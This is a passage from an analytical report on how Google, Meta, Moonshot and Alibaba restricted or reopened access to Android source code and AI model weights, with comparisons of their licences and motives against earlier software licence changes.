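QPR1 also contained more than Google had led developers to expect. In August, Android Developers' *Release notes* (2026) still said that quarterly updates went to both AOSP and Pixels and made no changes that would affect apps to programming interfaces, the commands through which apps use the system. QPR1 added a new package of interfaces and changed sixteen other packages, according to a Google comparison cited by Rudra. GrapheneOS (2026) said that no release since Honeycomb had added interfaces for app developers without also going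 to AOSP.

### How long an outside developer waits

Suppose a Google engineer finished an improvement to Android's Bluetooth software on 17 June 2026, the day after Android 17 came out, and Google included it in QPR1. How soon another developer could read the code would depend on that developer's access and Google's publishing policy.

| Developer | Could read the code | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| At a manufacturer with access to the internal branch | 17 June | None |
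| Outside, if Google still built Bluetooth in public | 17 June | None |
| Outside, if Google published each quarterly update promptly | About 15 September | About 90 days |
| Outside, under the 2026 schedule | By 4 December | Up to 170 days |

The outside developer would then need more time to adapt and test the code. The manufacturer could have done that work over the summer, though it might have had to wait for Google before shipping the result. Rudra reported that GrapheneOS had adapted its system to QPR1 before Google released the update, but had no permission to distribute it. Early access can still help a partner release soon after Google does. In June, GrapheneOS had already moved its system to Android 17 on release day and planned its first public version for the next day.

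Urgent security fixes come out faster, in the monthly patches. But heise notes that Google now uses those patches only for high-risk flaws and leaves others to quarterly updates. Partners also see fixes well before the public does. On 30 November 2026, GrapheneOS shipped patches from bulletins dated as late as May 2027, according to Releasebot's *GrapheneOS Release Notes* (2026).

### The objections of independent developers

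Volunteers and small organisations maintain several independent versions of Android, which its permissive licence allows. Losing the Pixel files immediately made their work harder. Nolen Johnson, a long-time contributor to one such version, LineageOS, told Android Authority that supporting Pixels would become "painful". Developers had previously added their own changes to Google's configuration files, but now they would have to start from the Android 15 files and examine finished software each month to work out what Google had altered. Holwerda (2025) reported in *Rumour* that the developers of CalyxOS, another independent version, said the omission seriously disrupted their work.

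GrapheneOS objects to the release schedule mainly on security grounds. Its developers say that some fixes in the September 2026 Pixel update were for standard Android code, which other manufacturers' phones also run, but that those manufacturers would not get them until QPR2. In a statement on its forum, GrapheneOS asked Google to resume publishing the source of QPR1 and QPR3, and to publish security patches soon after showing them to manufacturers. It argued that secrecy offers little protection because skilled people can work out a flaw from the finished patch. GrapheneOS said that if Google refused, it would hire people to work out the flaws this way and publish the results.

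The schedule can also delay support for new phones. Google launched the Pixel 11 in August without a memory-protection feature that GrapheneOS requires. QPR2 added the feature, but GrapheneOS could not support the phone until it had received and adapted the QPR2 source, according to anoni.net's *Conditions for GrapheneOS support on the Pixel 11* (2026). Because the source came late, GrapheneOS developers also had to reverse-engineer December's driver patches for older Pixels (Keverenge, *Pixel 11 gains the missing security feature that held back GrapheneOS support*, 2026).

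In 2026 Google began planning for Pixels to run finished versions of Android for months before outsiders could see the code. That gap between Pixels and everyone else matters more than the number of source releases a year. A reader commenting on LWN's *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year* (2026) called the new schedule a "nothingburger" that would make some independent versions about three months late. The reader said that Google had published source only about once a year for most of Android's history, and that the quarterly pattern was less than two years old. This fairly corrects claims that two releases a year is unusually few.

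### Commercial retreat or engineering choice

Google's engineering reasons best explain the move to private development. The merge conflicts were real, most of the work was already private, and people who built on finished releases lost little. Android Authority thought the decision made sense even though it looked bad.

Those reasons also partly explain the new release schedule. Google has to maintain another branch for each additional version it supports publicly, and other manufacturers had little use for some of those versions. According to Android Authority, many features that Pixels received through Android 16's quarterly updates were due to reach other brands only with Android 17. Google may also be short of staff. GrapheneOS says layoffs have left Google unable to cope with the number of flaws that AI models are now finding. If so, Google may be neglecting outsiders to save effort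 rather than to weaken them.

The stability argument for keeping QPR1 from other manufacturers is weaker. QPR1 had a serious fault that made phones freeze, but GrapheneOS traced it to Pixel driver code, which other brands do not use, and published its own fix. Google had also chosen the second and fourth quarters because those releases brought changes for app developers, yet QPR1 included new interfaces too.

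The treatment of Pixel code is even harder to explain on engineering grounds. Moving to a virtual reference device is a reason to stop supplying device trees, but not to remove the kernel's history. Handling requests through a form also seems to take more work than posting the files publicly. When Keverenge reported the new process, Android Authority had asked Google for its reasons and was awaiting a reply.

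Google has commercial reasons to restrict access. Its Pixel phones compete with its partners' phones, and exclusive features and earlier fixes make Pixels more attractive. Delaying the public release of code also makes a contract with Google more valuable, because the contract brings early access. In November 2026, GrapheneOS alleged that Google had questioned manufacturers about working with the project and threatened their app licences, as Rudra reported. The public evidence for this is the word of GrapheneOS, which is a party to the dispute. Motorola has agreed to support GrapheneOS on its phones, so any such pressure has not deterred every manufacturer.

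Google probably had both engineering and commercial motives. Engineering probably mattered more in March 2025, while commercial advantage is a more plausible motive for its handling of Pixel code and QPR1. But independent versions of Android take little business from Google, so it had less reason to shut them out than MongoDB or Redis had to shut out large hosts.

Google's treatment of the manufacturers that hold contracts could provide better evidence. If they could ship QPR1's fixes and features on the same day as Pixels, delaying the public source would give Google no advantage over them, and the engineering explanation would be stronger. If Google made them wait even for finished, tested code, that would support the commercial explanation. Google could also restore the kernel history and public downloads with little apparent effort, so a wish to simplify development would not easily explain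 a continued refusal. The most direct evidence would be Google's internal discussions and the terms of its app contracts. GrapheneOS is seeking introductions to prosecutors and regulators, who may be able to obtain both.

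## Meta, 2023 to 2026: from Llama to a closed model and part of the way back

Through its Llama models, Meta did more than any other Western company to make open weights common. In April 2026 it released its new flagship, Muse Spark, only as a closed model. In October it published the weights of a later version under a restrictive licence, but kept its strongest models private. Unlike Google with Android, Meta had attached its own conditions to Llama from the start.

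### The argument for giving Llama away

Meta offered the first Llama to researchers in February 2023, for non-commercial use only. Llama 2 followed in July with a licence that let most businesses use it. A year later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, explained the policy in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook closed rivals as more companies contributed to it. He wrote that many organisations wanted models they could run themselves, so that no supplier could change the terms or cut them off.

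Zuckerberg also thought openness was good for Meta. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’* reported that he was reacting to Apple's limits on what Meta could build for Apple devices. He did not want to depend on another competitor's closed platform for AI. He expected outsiders' tools and improvements to make Llama better, and argued that because the field was so competitive, Meta would not lose much of a lead by giving one model away.

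He wrote that Meta could afford to release Llama because selling access to models was not its business. Releasing it did not "undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research", he said, as it would for closed developers (quoted in Fortune, 2025). This was a fair description of a company that made its money from advertising, but not a commitment, and the argument would weaken if Meta began selling access itself.

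Llama was never open source as the Open Source Initiative defines it. In July 2023 the Initiative said Llama 2 did not qualify because Meta restricted how people could use it. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when a new version of Llama came out needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse. Only a handful of companies had that many users, and most of them were Meta's rivals.

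Smaller users also had to follow an acceptable use policy and, under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), display the words "Built with Llama" on products that used the model. The Llama 4 terms, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, gave individuals and companies based in the European Union no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Europeans could still use products that others had built with those models.

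Zuckerberg also said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024, three months before the essay, that he had not committed to releasing everything Meta built. He said Meta would keep a model private if its abilities changed in a way that made publishing it irresponsible. Elastic and Redis had given much firmer assurances before they changed their licences.

### From "careful" to a model for sale

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 disappointed many developers. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts allegations that Meta had manipulated the model's benchmark results. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and reorganised its AI work. Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer and head of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs.

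On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg set out the new lab's aims in an open letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that the benefits of superintelligence should be shared as broadly as possible, but that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

Asked about open source on Meta's earnings call the same day, he said his thinking had not particularly changed. He said Meta had always kept some models private and that he expected it to keep sharing leading ones. But he added that some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to use, and that Meta was wrestling with whether releasing them would mainly help competitors.

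This answer departed further from the 2024 essay than the letter did. Zuckerberg had treated safety as a possible reason not to release a model openly since at least April 2024, but the worry about competitors was harder to reconcile with his argument that giving a model away would do Meta little harm.

In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Meta was working on a model code-named Avocado that it might keep closed and sell access to. People who followed Meta closely therefore had more than eight months' warning that its next flagship might not be open. They had to infer this from a letter, an answer to an analyst and the Bloomberg report, because Meta did not announce a change of policy.

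### Muse Spark and the safety explanation

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 through its own app and website, and gave selected developers a private preview of a programming interface. Meta had published weights from every generation of Llama but had kept other models private, so The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* overstated the break when it called Muse Spark Meta's first AI model without open weights. Zuckerberg wrote on Threads, Meta's social network, that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

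Many developers were upset. The software engineer Addy Osmani wrote that he understood the decision but hoped Meta would revisit it. Meta had released no open successor to Llama of similar standing.

In May, Wang said that Meta's safety checks had made Muse Spark unsuitable for open release. Test results in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* are consistent with this, though Wang may not have had them in mind. Meta judged that, before safeguards, the model's chemical and biological capabilities probably reached the company's "high risk" category. It then added several layers of protection, reported that the model was very good at refusing dangerous requests, and released it in the Meta AI app.

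These findings could justify a closed release and still rule out an open one. With a closed model, Meta can filter requests and answers on its own servers, watch for misuse and fix a weakness when someone finds it. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters and may be able to train it to stop refusing requests. If Meta's tests missed something, it cannot recall the copies.

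Safety was probably not the only reason, however. Months before Muse Spark was released, Zuckerberg had talked about helping competitors, and Bloomberg had reported that Meta might sell a closed model. Wang also gave his explanation a month after the launch.

Meta began selling access to its models more widely that summer. On 9 July it introduced a paid tier for developers with Muse Spark 1.1. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1*, linked the move to the company's search for revenue from AI. Developers pay by the token, a word or piece of a word. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Meta charged a fraction of the $25 to $50 per million output tokens that Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable or stronger models. Zuckerberg said other labs' pricing had "very high margins". Two years after Zuckerberg's essay, Meta was selling access to its models,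 so publishing their weights could cost it revenue.

### An essay, a small open model and a promise

Zuckerberg argued for openness again in August in a new essay, which he promoted with an opinion piece in the Wall Street Journal and other media appearances (Fortune, 2026). He argued that restricting access to foreign open models would not work, and that the United States should instead aim to have the best ones. He asked Washington to remove "hurdles" that made it harder for American open models to compete. Meta also said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

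On 10 August Meta released a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0. Hugging Face (2026), a site where developers share models, described it as a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse, meaning that Meta used Muse's outputs to train it. People can run it on their own computers for tasks such as coding and analysing documents.

This was more generous than any Llama licence. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* noted that Meta had dropped the user threshold and the acceptable use policy. The analysts thought the release cost Meta almost no revenue, because a model that size would not have won much paid business against Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the French developer Mistral. They did see a drawback in losing usage data, which Meta can collect when developers use its paid service but not when they run a model themselves. Muse Glimmer showed that Meta was willing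 to use a true open-source licence, but the release was weak evidence of what Meta would do with a model it could sell.

### Muse Spark Open

Meta published the larger model on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which the model uses 42 billion at a time. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the model promised in August. PyTorch is a widely used set of AI programming tools that began at Meta.

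Meta had therefore kept its promise, but Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer its best model. Meta had since released Muse Spark 1.3 and, days before Muse Spark Open, two stronger closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, placed the Muse Wonder models level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on traditional benchmarks, behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Meta wanted to keep Muse Wonder proprietary and that Wang cited security and performance as reasons.

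The delay was nevertheless short. Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model sometime between 9 July and 10 August, about nine to fourteen weeks before the open version. Lambert estimated that the open version scored only one point lower than the closed one on a widely used index of model performance. It was still the strongest open-weight model from an American developer when it was released.

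The release also weakens one of the reasons Zuckerberg gave in 2025, that large models were impractical for outsiders. Few people own a computer that can run 816 billion parameters, although Meta advertised that two high-end Apple desktops could do it together. But most users don't need to run the model themselves, because hosting services can run it for them. Meta named seven that offered it on the first day, including Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq. It did not say in the announcement whether any of them paid for the right to offer it.

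### The Muse licence

Meta wrote a new licence for Muse Spark Open, the Muse Model License, instead of using Apache 2.0. It said the licence had "limited commercial terms" and that many developers could use the model for free. Lambert's summary shows that Meta brought back most of Llama's conditions but replaced the limit on users with one on revenue.

| Term | Llama 4 | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
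|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that need a separate licence | Those with over 700 million monthly users | None | Those with over $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Required branding | "Built with Llama" | None | "Built with Muse" |
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Using outputs to train other models | Allowed, but the new model's name must begin with "Llama" | No special condition | Unclear, because the licence conditions also cover outputs |

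The revenue figure is Lambert's, and not every published account agrees with it. If he is right, the limit applies to a company's total revenue, not just its revenue from the model. A software company with sales of $250 million a year would exceed it even if its products had only a few thousand users. Meta can therefore ask far more companies for payment or other terms than it could with Llama. Lambert notes that other developers use similar clauses to get a share of what hosts earn.

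The licence allows internal research and internal applications, so the conditions matter most to companies that build the model into a product or sell access to it. A young hosting company below the threshold could offer Muse Spark Open without paying Meta, but would need a new agreement once it passed the threshold. Meta could then share in the host's growth or, if it saw the host as a threat to its own paid service, ask for terms the host could not accept.

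Lambert doubts that Meta will enforce all of this. He writes that almost nobody complied with Llama's branding rule, and he expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations. No court has tested the licence. He still thinks complex, unusual licences are an unnecessary risk for developers trying to win users back. Large businesses will probably be the most cautious, since they have lawyers who read licences and enough money to be worth suing.

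### What Meta did about safety before October

The open version of Muse Spark 1.2 differed from the one Meta had sold. Meta said in the model card, as quoted by Lambert, that it had given the open version extra safety training to make it "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". Meta still recommended that developers add their own protections. This fits Wang's explanation in May, because Meta was addressing the loss of its server-side filters.

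Meta said the open model also met the release thresholds in its safety framework, which covers the most severe risks. It published results in the model card and said a full evaluation report would follow. Meta therefore relied on its own tests when it decided to publish the weights, and outsiders did not have the full report at release.

Meta had called the April model unsuitable for release, but five months after Wang's remark it published the weights of a later version. The extra training may have solved the problem. Meta may also have become more willing to accept the risk as Chinese developers published stronger models, since withholding its own would then do less to keep dangerous abilities out of reach. Comparing the two models' results on chemical and biological tests before safeguards were added would help distinguish these explanations. Testing how easily someone could remove the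 new safety training would also help, because the ability to remove it is the main difference between an open model and a closed one.

### Why Meta changed course twice

Commercial interest probably explains more of Meta's behaviour than any other factor, though Meta has seldom given it as the main reason. The company's clearest statement of it came in 2025, when Zuckerberg worried about helping competitors. crypto.news argued that Meta closed Muse Spark because OpenAI and Anthropic were earning billions from paid access, revenue that Meta's open approach could not capture. It also reported that Meta expected capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, nearly double the 2025 level. Spending on that scale uses up much of Meta's advertising cash, so the company had good reason to look for another source of income.

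Meta's low prices complicate the commercial explanation. A company that urgently needed money from its models would probably not have charged a fraction of what its rivals did, and Meta can subsidise AI with advertising, as DeepLearning.AI points out. But Meta may have been accepting thin margins to win customers, as late entrants to a market often do. Its licences fit the commercial explanation better. Meta gave away the small model on the most permissive terms, put a revenue limit on the large one and kept the best for its own products and customers.

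The poor reception of Llama 4 probably contributed less directly to Meta's move to a closed model, by leading the company to start again under new leaders, who then had a stronger model to sell. Meta responded to the reception by spending heavily on new staff and a new lab, and Ars Technica described Muse Spark as a clean break from Llama. A weak model does not by itself give a company a reason to close the next one. A developer that has fallen behind may gain more from openness, because people who would not pay for its model may still use it for free.

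Chinese competition helps to explain the return. Zuckerberg made it a central theme of his August essay, and Lambert's comparison supports his concern. Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that are better than the best Western one, excluding Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American start-up Reflection. Muse Spark Open ranks behind two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3. Developers could still use free models if Meta kept its own closed, so Meta risked losing those developers to Chinese models. Competition explains the April decision less well, because Chinese developers were already publishing strong models by then.

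Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* put more emphasis on customers, suggesting that Meta had responded to the rising cost of running AI and to businesses' wish to control their own models. This is an analyst's interpretation, but it is close to Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that organisations did not want to depend on a closed supplier. Meta may have found that this was still true after it became a closed supplier itself.

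Zuckerberg also had a political reason to publish something in August. A request for government help for American open models would have been unconvincing from a company whose newest models were all closed. Muse Glimmer and the promise of Muse Spark 1.2 made him a more credible advocate. His stated aim of competing with China is compatible with Meta's interest in more favourable rules, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more. But Meta's need for goodwill in Washington could fade, and Zuckerberg's promise covered only Muse Spark 1.2.

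## Moonshot and Alibaba, 2026: open weights with a charge for hosts

Before Meta published Muse Spark Open with its revenue limit, two Chinese developers had released large models that big hosts could not sell without a separate agreement. Moonshot AI, a start-up founded in 2023, attached this condition to Kimi K3 in July 2026, tightening the terms of a model family it had already opened. Alibaba attached a similar condition to its largest Qwen model in August, but it would previously have kept the weights of a top model closed.

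### Why Moonshot needs hosts

A developer that publishes its weights faces the problem that MongoDB and Redis complained about. Any company with enough hardware can sell access to the model. Under a permissive licence, the developer receives nothing from this, although it alone paid for the training. The technology blog Interconnected wrote that Chinese developers of open models had earned money only by selling access through their own services, which had limited reach, so other companies collected some of the revenue.

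Kimi K3 is especially exposed to this because it is too large for most of its users to run themselves. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so most businesses will buy access from a provider. On 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison found seven providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so customers would not save money by choosing Moonshot.

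Moonshot could have kept K3 closed, as it had its first Kimi model, but that model attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. Interconnected credits that decision with making Moonshot known to American programmers, who found the later models cheap and effective.

Moonshot also lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone who wants K3. It first offered the model through its own platform on 16 July and had to pause new sign-ups because of demand. Some businesses would not have signed up anyway, because they do not want to send sensitive data to servers run by a Chinese company. Hosts can serve both groups, so a share of their revenue would be income that Moonshot could not easily earn alone. Moonshot also has investors to satisfy. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *中国AI新星谈判美国AI巨头，要分30%收入* (2026), reported that the company had raised more than $2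 billion in May and was preparing for a possible listing in Hong Kong.

### From a branding rule to a separate agreement

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a *Modified MIT License* (2025), which added one requirement to the ordinary MIT text. A company had to display "Kimi K2" prominently in any commercial product that used the model and had more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A large cloud company could sell access to K2 without paying Moonshot or asking its permission.

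The K3 licence, published with Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, keeps the branding rule and adds a condition for model-hosting businesses. It defines this business, which it calls "Model as a Service", as giving third parties access to a language model, or to further training of one, while letting them exercise "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". A company that sells programmers access to K3 and lets them send any request they like clearly meets this definition.

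The definition excludes finished products that use a model only within particular features, such as an accounting program that drafts reminders to late payers. It also excludes services that merely pass requests to models hosted by someone else.

A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it or any affiliate runs a hosting business and their combined revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. All revenue counts, including sales unrelated to AI. The licence exempts internal use, defined as use that does not make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to third parties. It also exempts anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot's own products or a host Moonshot has certified.

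The examples below are invented.

| Company | Yearly revenue, including affiliates | Use of K3 | Needs an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small host | $15 million | Sells $5 million of access | No |
| Larger host | $25 million | Sells $1 million of access | Yes |
| Small host owned by a large group | $500 million | Sells $1 million of access | Yes |
| Software company with no hosting business | $100 million | Builds K3 into an accounting program | No |
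| Bank with no hosting business | $1 billion | Lets staff use K3 internally | No |

The licence does not set a price for the agreement. If the larger host paid 30% of its K3 revenue, the highest share news reports mention, it would owe Moonshot $300,000 a year and have $700,000 left for machines, electricity and staff. If those costs came to more than that, it would lose money on K3, and raising its price would be difficult while Moonshot sold the same model for $15 per million output tokens and paid no fee. The small host would owe nothing, although it sells five times as much access.

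Interconnected called the threshold "comically low" and predicted that almost every cloud platform that resells models would exceed it. Read literally, the condition also covers uses other than hosting. A company that meets both tests would have to reach an agreement before using K3 for "any commercial purpose", even if it hosts only other developers' models. Amazon's online shop, for example, would need an agreement to build its own copy of K3 into a shopping assistant because its affiliate AWS sells access to AI models, while a retailer of the same size with no hosting business would not.

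The branding rule uses a different test. It applies to a single product or service with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue (about $240 million a year). Customers of certified hosts are exempt, so a company with a very popular app can avoid displaying "Kimi K3" by buying access from one of them. This makes certification more valuable to hosts and gives Moonshot more to offer in return for a share of revenue.

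### The 30% figure and the talks with US cloud companies

The 30% figure comes from Reuters, which attributed it to unnamed sources. 凤凰网's *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report from early August, mentioned it alongside the terms of the K3 licence, so readers could think the licence sets the rate. 吕's *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑* (2026) described 30% as a ceiling, with the actual share negotiated case by case.

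On 26 August Reuters reported that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host K3 on their clouds. Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3-related services, according to China Economic Review's *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). Reuters's sources said this matched the terms Moonshot had outlined to other large customers, but that the talks were at an early stage and might not produce an agreement. The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue* gave the same figure, but both articles repeat the Reuters report, so they do not confirm it independently. The 30% is best read as Moonshot's opening request, since no published contract shows what a host pays.

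凤凰网 listed three unresolved issues in the talks: how to divide the revenue, who could access customer data, and how to count and audit tokens. Auditing matters because a developer that takes a share of usage fees has to trust the host's record of usage. At $15 per million output tokens, a 30% share is worth $4.50 to Moonshot, so it would lose $4.50 for every million output tokens a host failed to report. Access to data is probably harder to settle, because usage records would help Moonshot improve its models, but some customers would choose an American cloud to keep their data away from a Chinese company.

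Moonshot has had more success with smaller companies. 凤凰网 reported that Moonshot had reached similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, and that Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, announced one in July without disclosing the rate. These deals show that some companies will accept a revenue share in principle, but they are weaker evidence about Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which have many other models to sell and would give up a share of much larger sums.

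Politics may also decide the outcome. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July that Washington might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. The government could act against a contract more easily than against a download. US officials accused the company of using Anthropic's Fable model to help develop K3 through distillation, the technique Meta used to make Muse Glimmer from its own larger model. Moonshot denied the accusation and attributed K3's improvement to original changes in its architecture.

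### Alibaba opens a top model

Alibaba, one of Moonshot's investors, is in a very different position because it owns China's largest cloud business. It can serve its own models at scale, and free models can bring customers to its cloud. The newsletter AI Central reported that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described local and cloud models as complementary, because developers who used open Qwen models locally also needed cloud computing for their finished products.

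Alibaba published many, but not all, Qwen models under Apache 2.0. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT*, an older licence, required companies to request permission if their product had more than 100 million monthly users. According to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, from DeepLearning.AI, Alibaba had withheld the weights of its top-tier models since late 2025. In April 2026 the company said it would keep releasing open models in "developer-friendly sizes" and reserve its most capable models for paying customers, AI Central reported.

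Four months later, on 12 August, Alibaba's Qwen team released the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, its first open release of a Max-class model. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them for each token. Moonshot had published K3 sixteen days earlier, and Alibaba may have decided that it would lose users if it kept its own best model closed. It may also have seen Moonshot's licence as a way to publish the weights without letting large rivals sell the model freely.

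The version Alibaba published has fewer features than the one it sells. The Qwen model card describes the open version as text-only, with a reasoning step that users cannot turn off. The paid version, Qwen3.8-Max, also accepts images, lets users skip the reasoning step, and includes built-in tools. By default, it can take into account one million tokens of text at once, while the open version handles about 262,000 unless the user extends it. A host that reached an agreement with Alibaba would therefore still sell a more limited product than Alibaba's own, unless the agreement also gave it the missing features.

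### What Alibaba's licence requires

Reuters reported in early August that Alibaba planned to take a share of revenue from major users of Qwen3.8-Max, under an arrangement similar to Moonshot's. 凤凰网 noted that Alibaba had not yet decided the rate. On 13 August 吕 cited market talk that the threshold was $20 million over 12 months, and wrote that Alibaba had not responded.

Accounts of the published licence give a higher figure. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) reported that a company needs a separate commercial licence if its total revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 consecutive months and it runs a model-hosting business or an "AI Work Assistant". eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026), which relied on other reports, gave the same threshold. It added that internal use is exempt and that the licence excludes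 some single-purpose tools and tools unrelated to productivity.

The early reports were therefore right that Alibaba would require large commercial users to negotiate, but the $20 million threshold was wrong or out of date. Neither account of the licence mentions a revenue share, though Alibaba could still ask for one in the separate contracts, charge a fixed fee, or refuse to license a company it sees as a threat. The reported plan for a revenue share comes from unnamed sources and is less well supported than Moonshot's, for which at least one partner has announced a revenue-sharing deal.

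Alibaba's licence differs from K3's mainly in its clause on work assistants. Moonshot lets a company of any size build K3 into a finished product if neither it nor an affiliate has a hosting business. Alibaba's licence also covers large companies that sell AI assistants for work. Alibaba sells such assistants itself, including the coding tool Qoder and the office assistant QwenWork, so the licence protects its applications as well as its cloud business.

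Two days after the large model, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0. eWeek read the pair as a sales strategy in which developers start with the free small model and "inevitably" reach the $50 million threshold as they grow and need the larger one. This overstates how many will have to pay, because a manufacturer with billions in revenue could use the large model internally without needing a licence. But releasing the two models on different terms does resemble Meta's approach with Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open.

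### How the terms compare with the software licences

The SSPL and HashiCorp's version of the Business Source License also target companies that sell access to someone else's work, but they define those companies differently and set different terms for them.

| Licence | Who faces the condition | What they must do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSPL | Anyone who offers the software as a service | Publish the code behind the service, or buy another licence | Never |
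| HashiCorp's Business Source License | Anyone whose paid product hosts or embeds the software and competes with HashiCorp's version | Buy another licence | Four years after each version's release |
| Kimi K3 licence | Companies in groups with a model-hosting business and over $20 million in yearly revenue | Reach an agreement with Moonshot | No end date |
| Qwen3.8-Max licence | Model hosts and makers of AI work assistants with over $50 million in yearly revenue | Obtain a licence from Alibaba | No end date reported |

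The K3 licence is more lenient towards small hosts than either software licence, since the SSPL and HashiCorp's terms apply to companies of any size. A revenue threshold is also easier to apply than HashiCorp's test of whether two products significantly overlap, although the term "meaningful control" could cause similar disputes over products that combine a finished application with open access to a model.

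K3's terms are in one respect stricter for a large host than the SSPL, which allows hosting without the owner's consent, though on conditions few companies would accept. Moonshot's licence has no equivalent, so a large host must negotiate with Moonshot or go without K3. The licence also lacks the Business Source License's automatic conversion to an open-source licence. This probably matters little to hosts, because models become outdated quickly, but it means that K3 may never become free for everyone to sell.

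The companies also wanted different things from hosts. MongoDB had most to gain if other hosts stayed away, while Moonshot needs them to keep hosting its models and pay to do so. Redis is a closer precedent for Moonshot because it also asked cloud providers to agree terms, though AWS and Google backed a fork instead. Alibaba is more like MongoDB, since it would probably be content if large customers bought Qwen from its own cloud.

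### Whether "open weight" is a fair label

Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" rather than open source. Willison credited the company with using the term consistently in its own materials, and noted that the new licence no longer describes itself as a modified MIT licence. K3's terms single out hosting businesses, so they could not meet the Open Source Definition. The milder K2 licence had already raised doubts. In July 2025 Stef, a contributor to the Open Source Initiative's discussion list, asked what others thought of its branding rule after seeing people argue online that it was incompatible with the definition (*A new kind of badgeware license?*).

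"Open weight" is a fair description of K3, since anyone can download the parameters, run them, change them and share the result. Moonshot chose its words more carefully than Elastic, which called its products "free and open" after moving them to source-available licences. But the label describes only whether people can get the weights, so a business that plans to host a model has to read the licence. Qwen3.8-27B is also open weight, and any company may sell access to it, while most large cloud companies need Moonshot's agreement to sell access to K3.

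MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has been more restrictive than Moonshot. Its licence for the M2.7 model (MiniMax, 2026) allows non-commercial use on terms like those of the MIT licence but requires prior written permission for any commercial use. A small firm that could sell access to K3 without paying Moonshot would need MiniMax's permission before earning anything from M2.7.

DeepSeek instead raised the price of its own service. 吕 reported that from 17 August it charged 27 yuan per million output tokens for V4 Pro at peak hours, up from 6 yuan, and half the peak price at other times. If V4 Pro carries the MIT licence that Lambert lists for DeepSeek's models, other hosts can offer it for less without paying DeepSeek.

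## How the firms signalled, timed and justified the change

Few of these companies gave users a clear warning. Most sold a paid version of their product long before they restricted the free one, but many companies that never restrict anything also sell paid versions. The table compares the cases as of early December 2026. Alibaba is an awkward fit because it attached its restrictions to a kind of model it had previously kept closed.

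| Company and change | Earlier promise | First sign | Notice | Commercial situation | Stated reason | Later return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, October 2018 | None known | Own hosted service, June 2016 | None | Fast growth, losses, listed a year earlier | Cloud companies gave little back | No |
| Elastic, January 2021 | Never to change the licence of its open code (2018) | Closed add-ons, by early 2018 | A few weeks | Listed and doing well | Cloud hosting; later, misuse of its name | AGPL added, August 2024 |
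| HashiCorp, August 2023 | None known | Paid hosted version of Terraform | None, but old versions got fixes until the end of 2023 | Slowing growth, losses, a promise to break even | Vendors contributed too little | No |
| Redis, March 2024 | Core would always be BSD (2018 to 2021) | Tighter licence for add-ons, August 2018 | None, but old versions kept getting fixes | Most commercial sales went through large clouds | Cloud companies did not pay; a simpler product | AGPL added, May 2025 |
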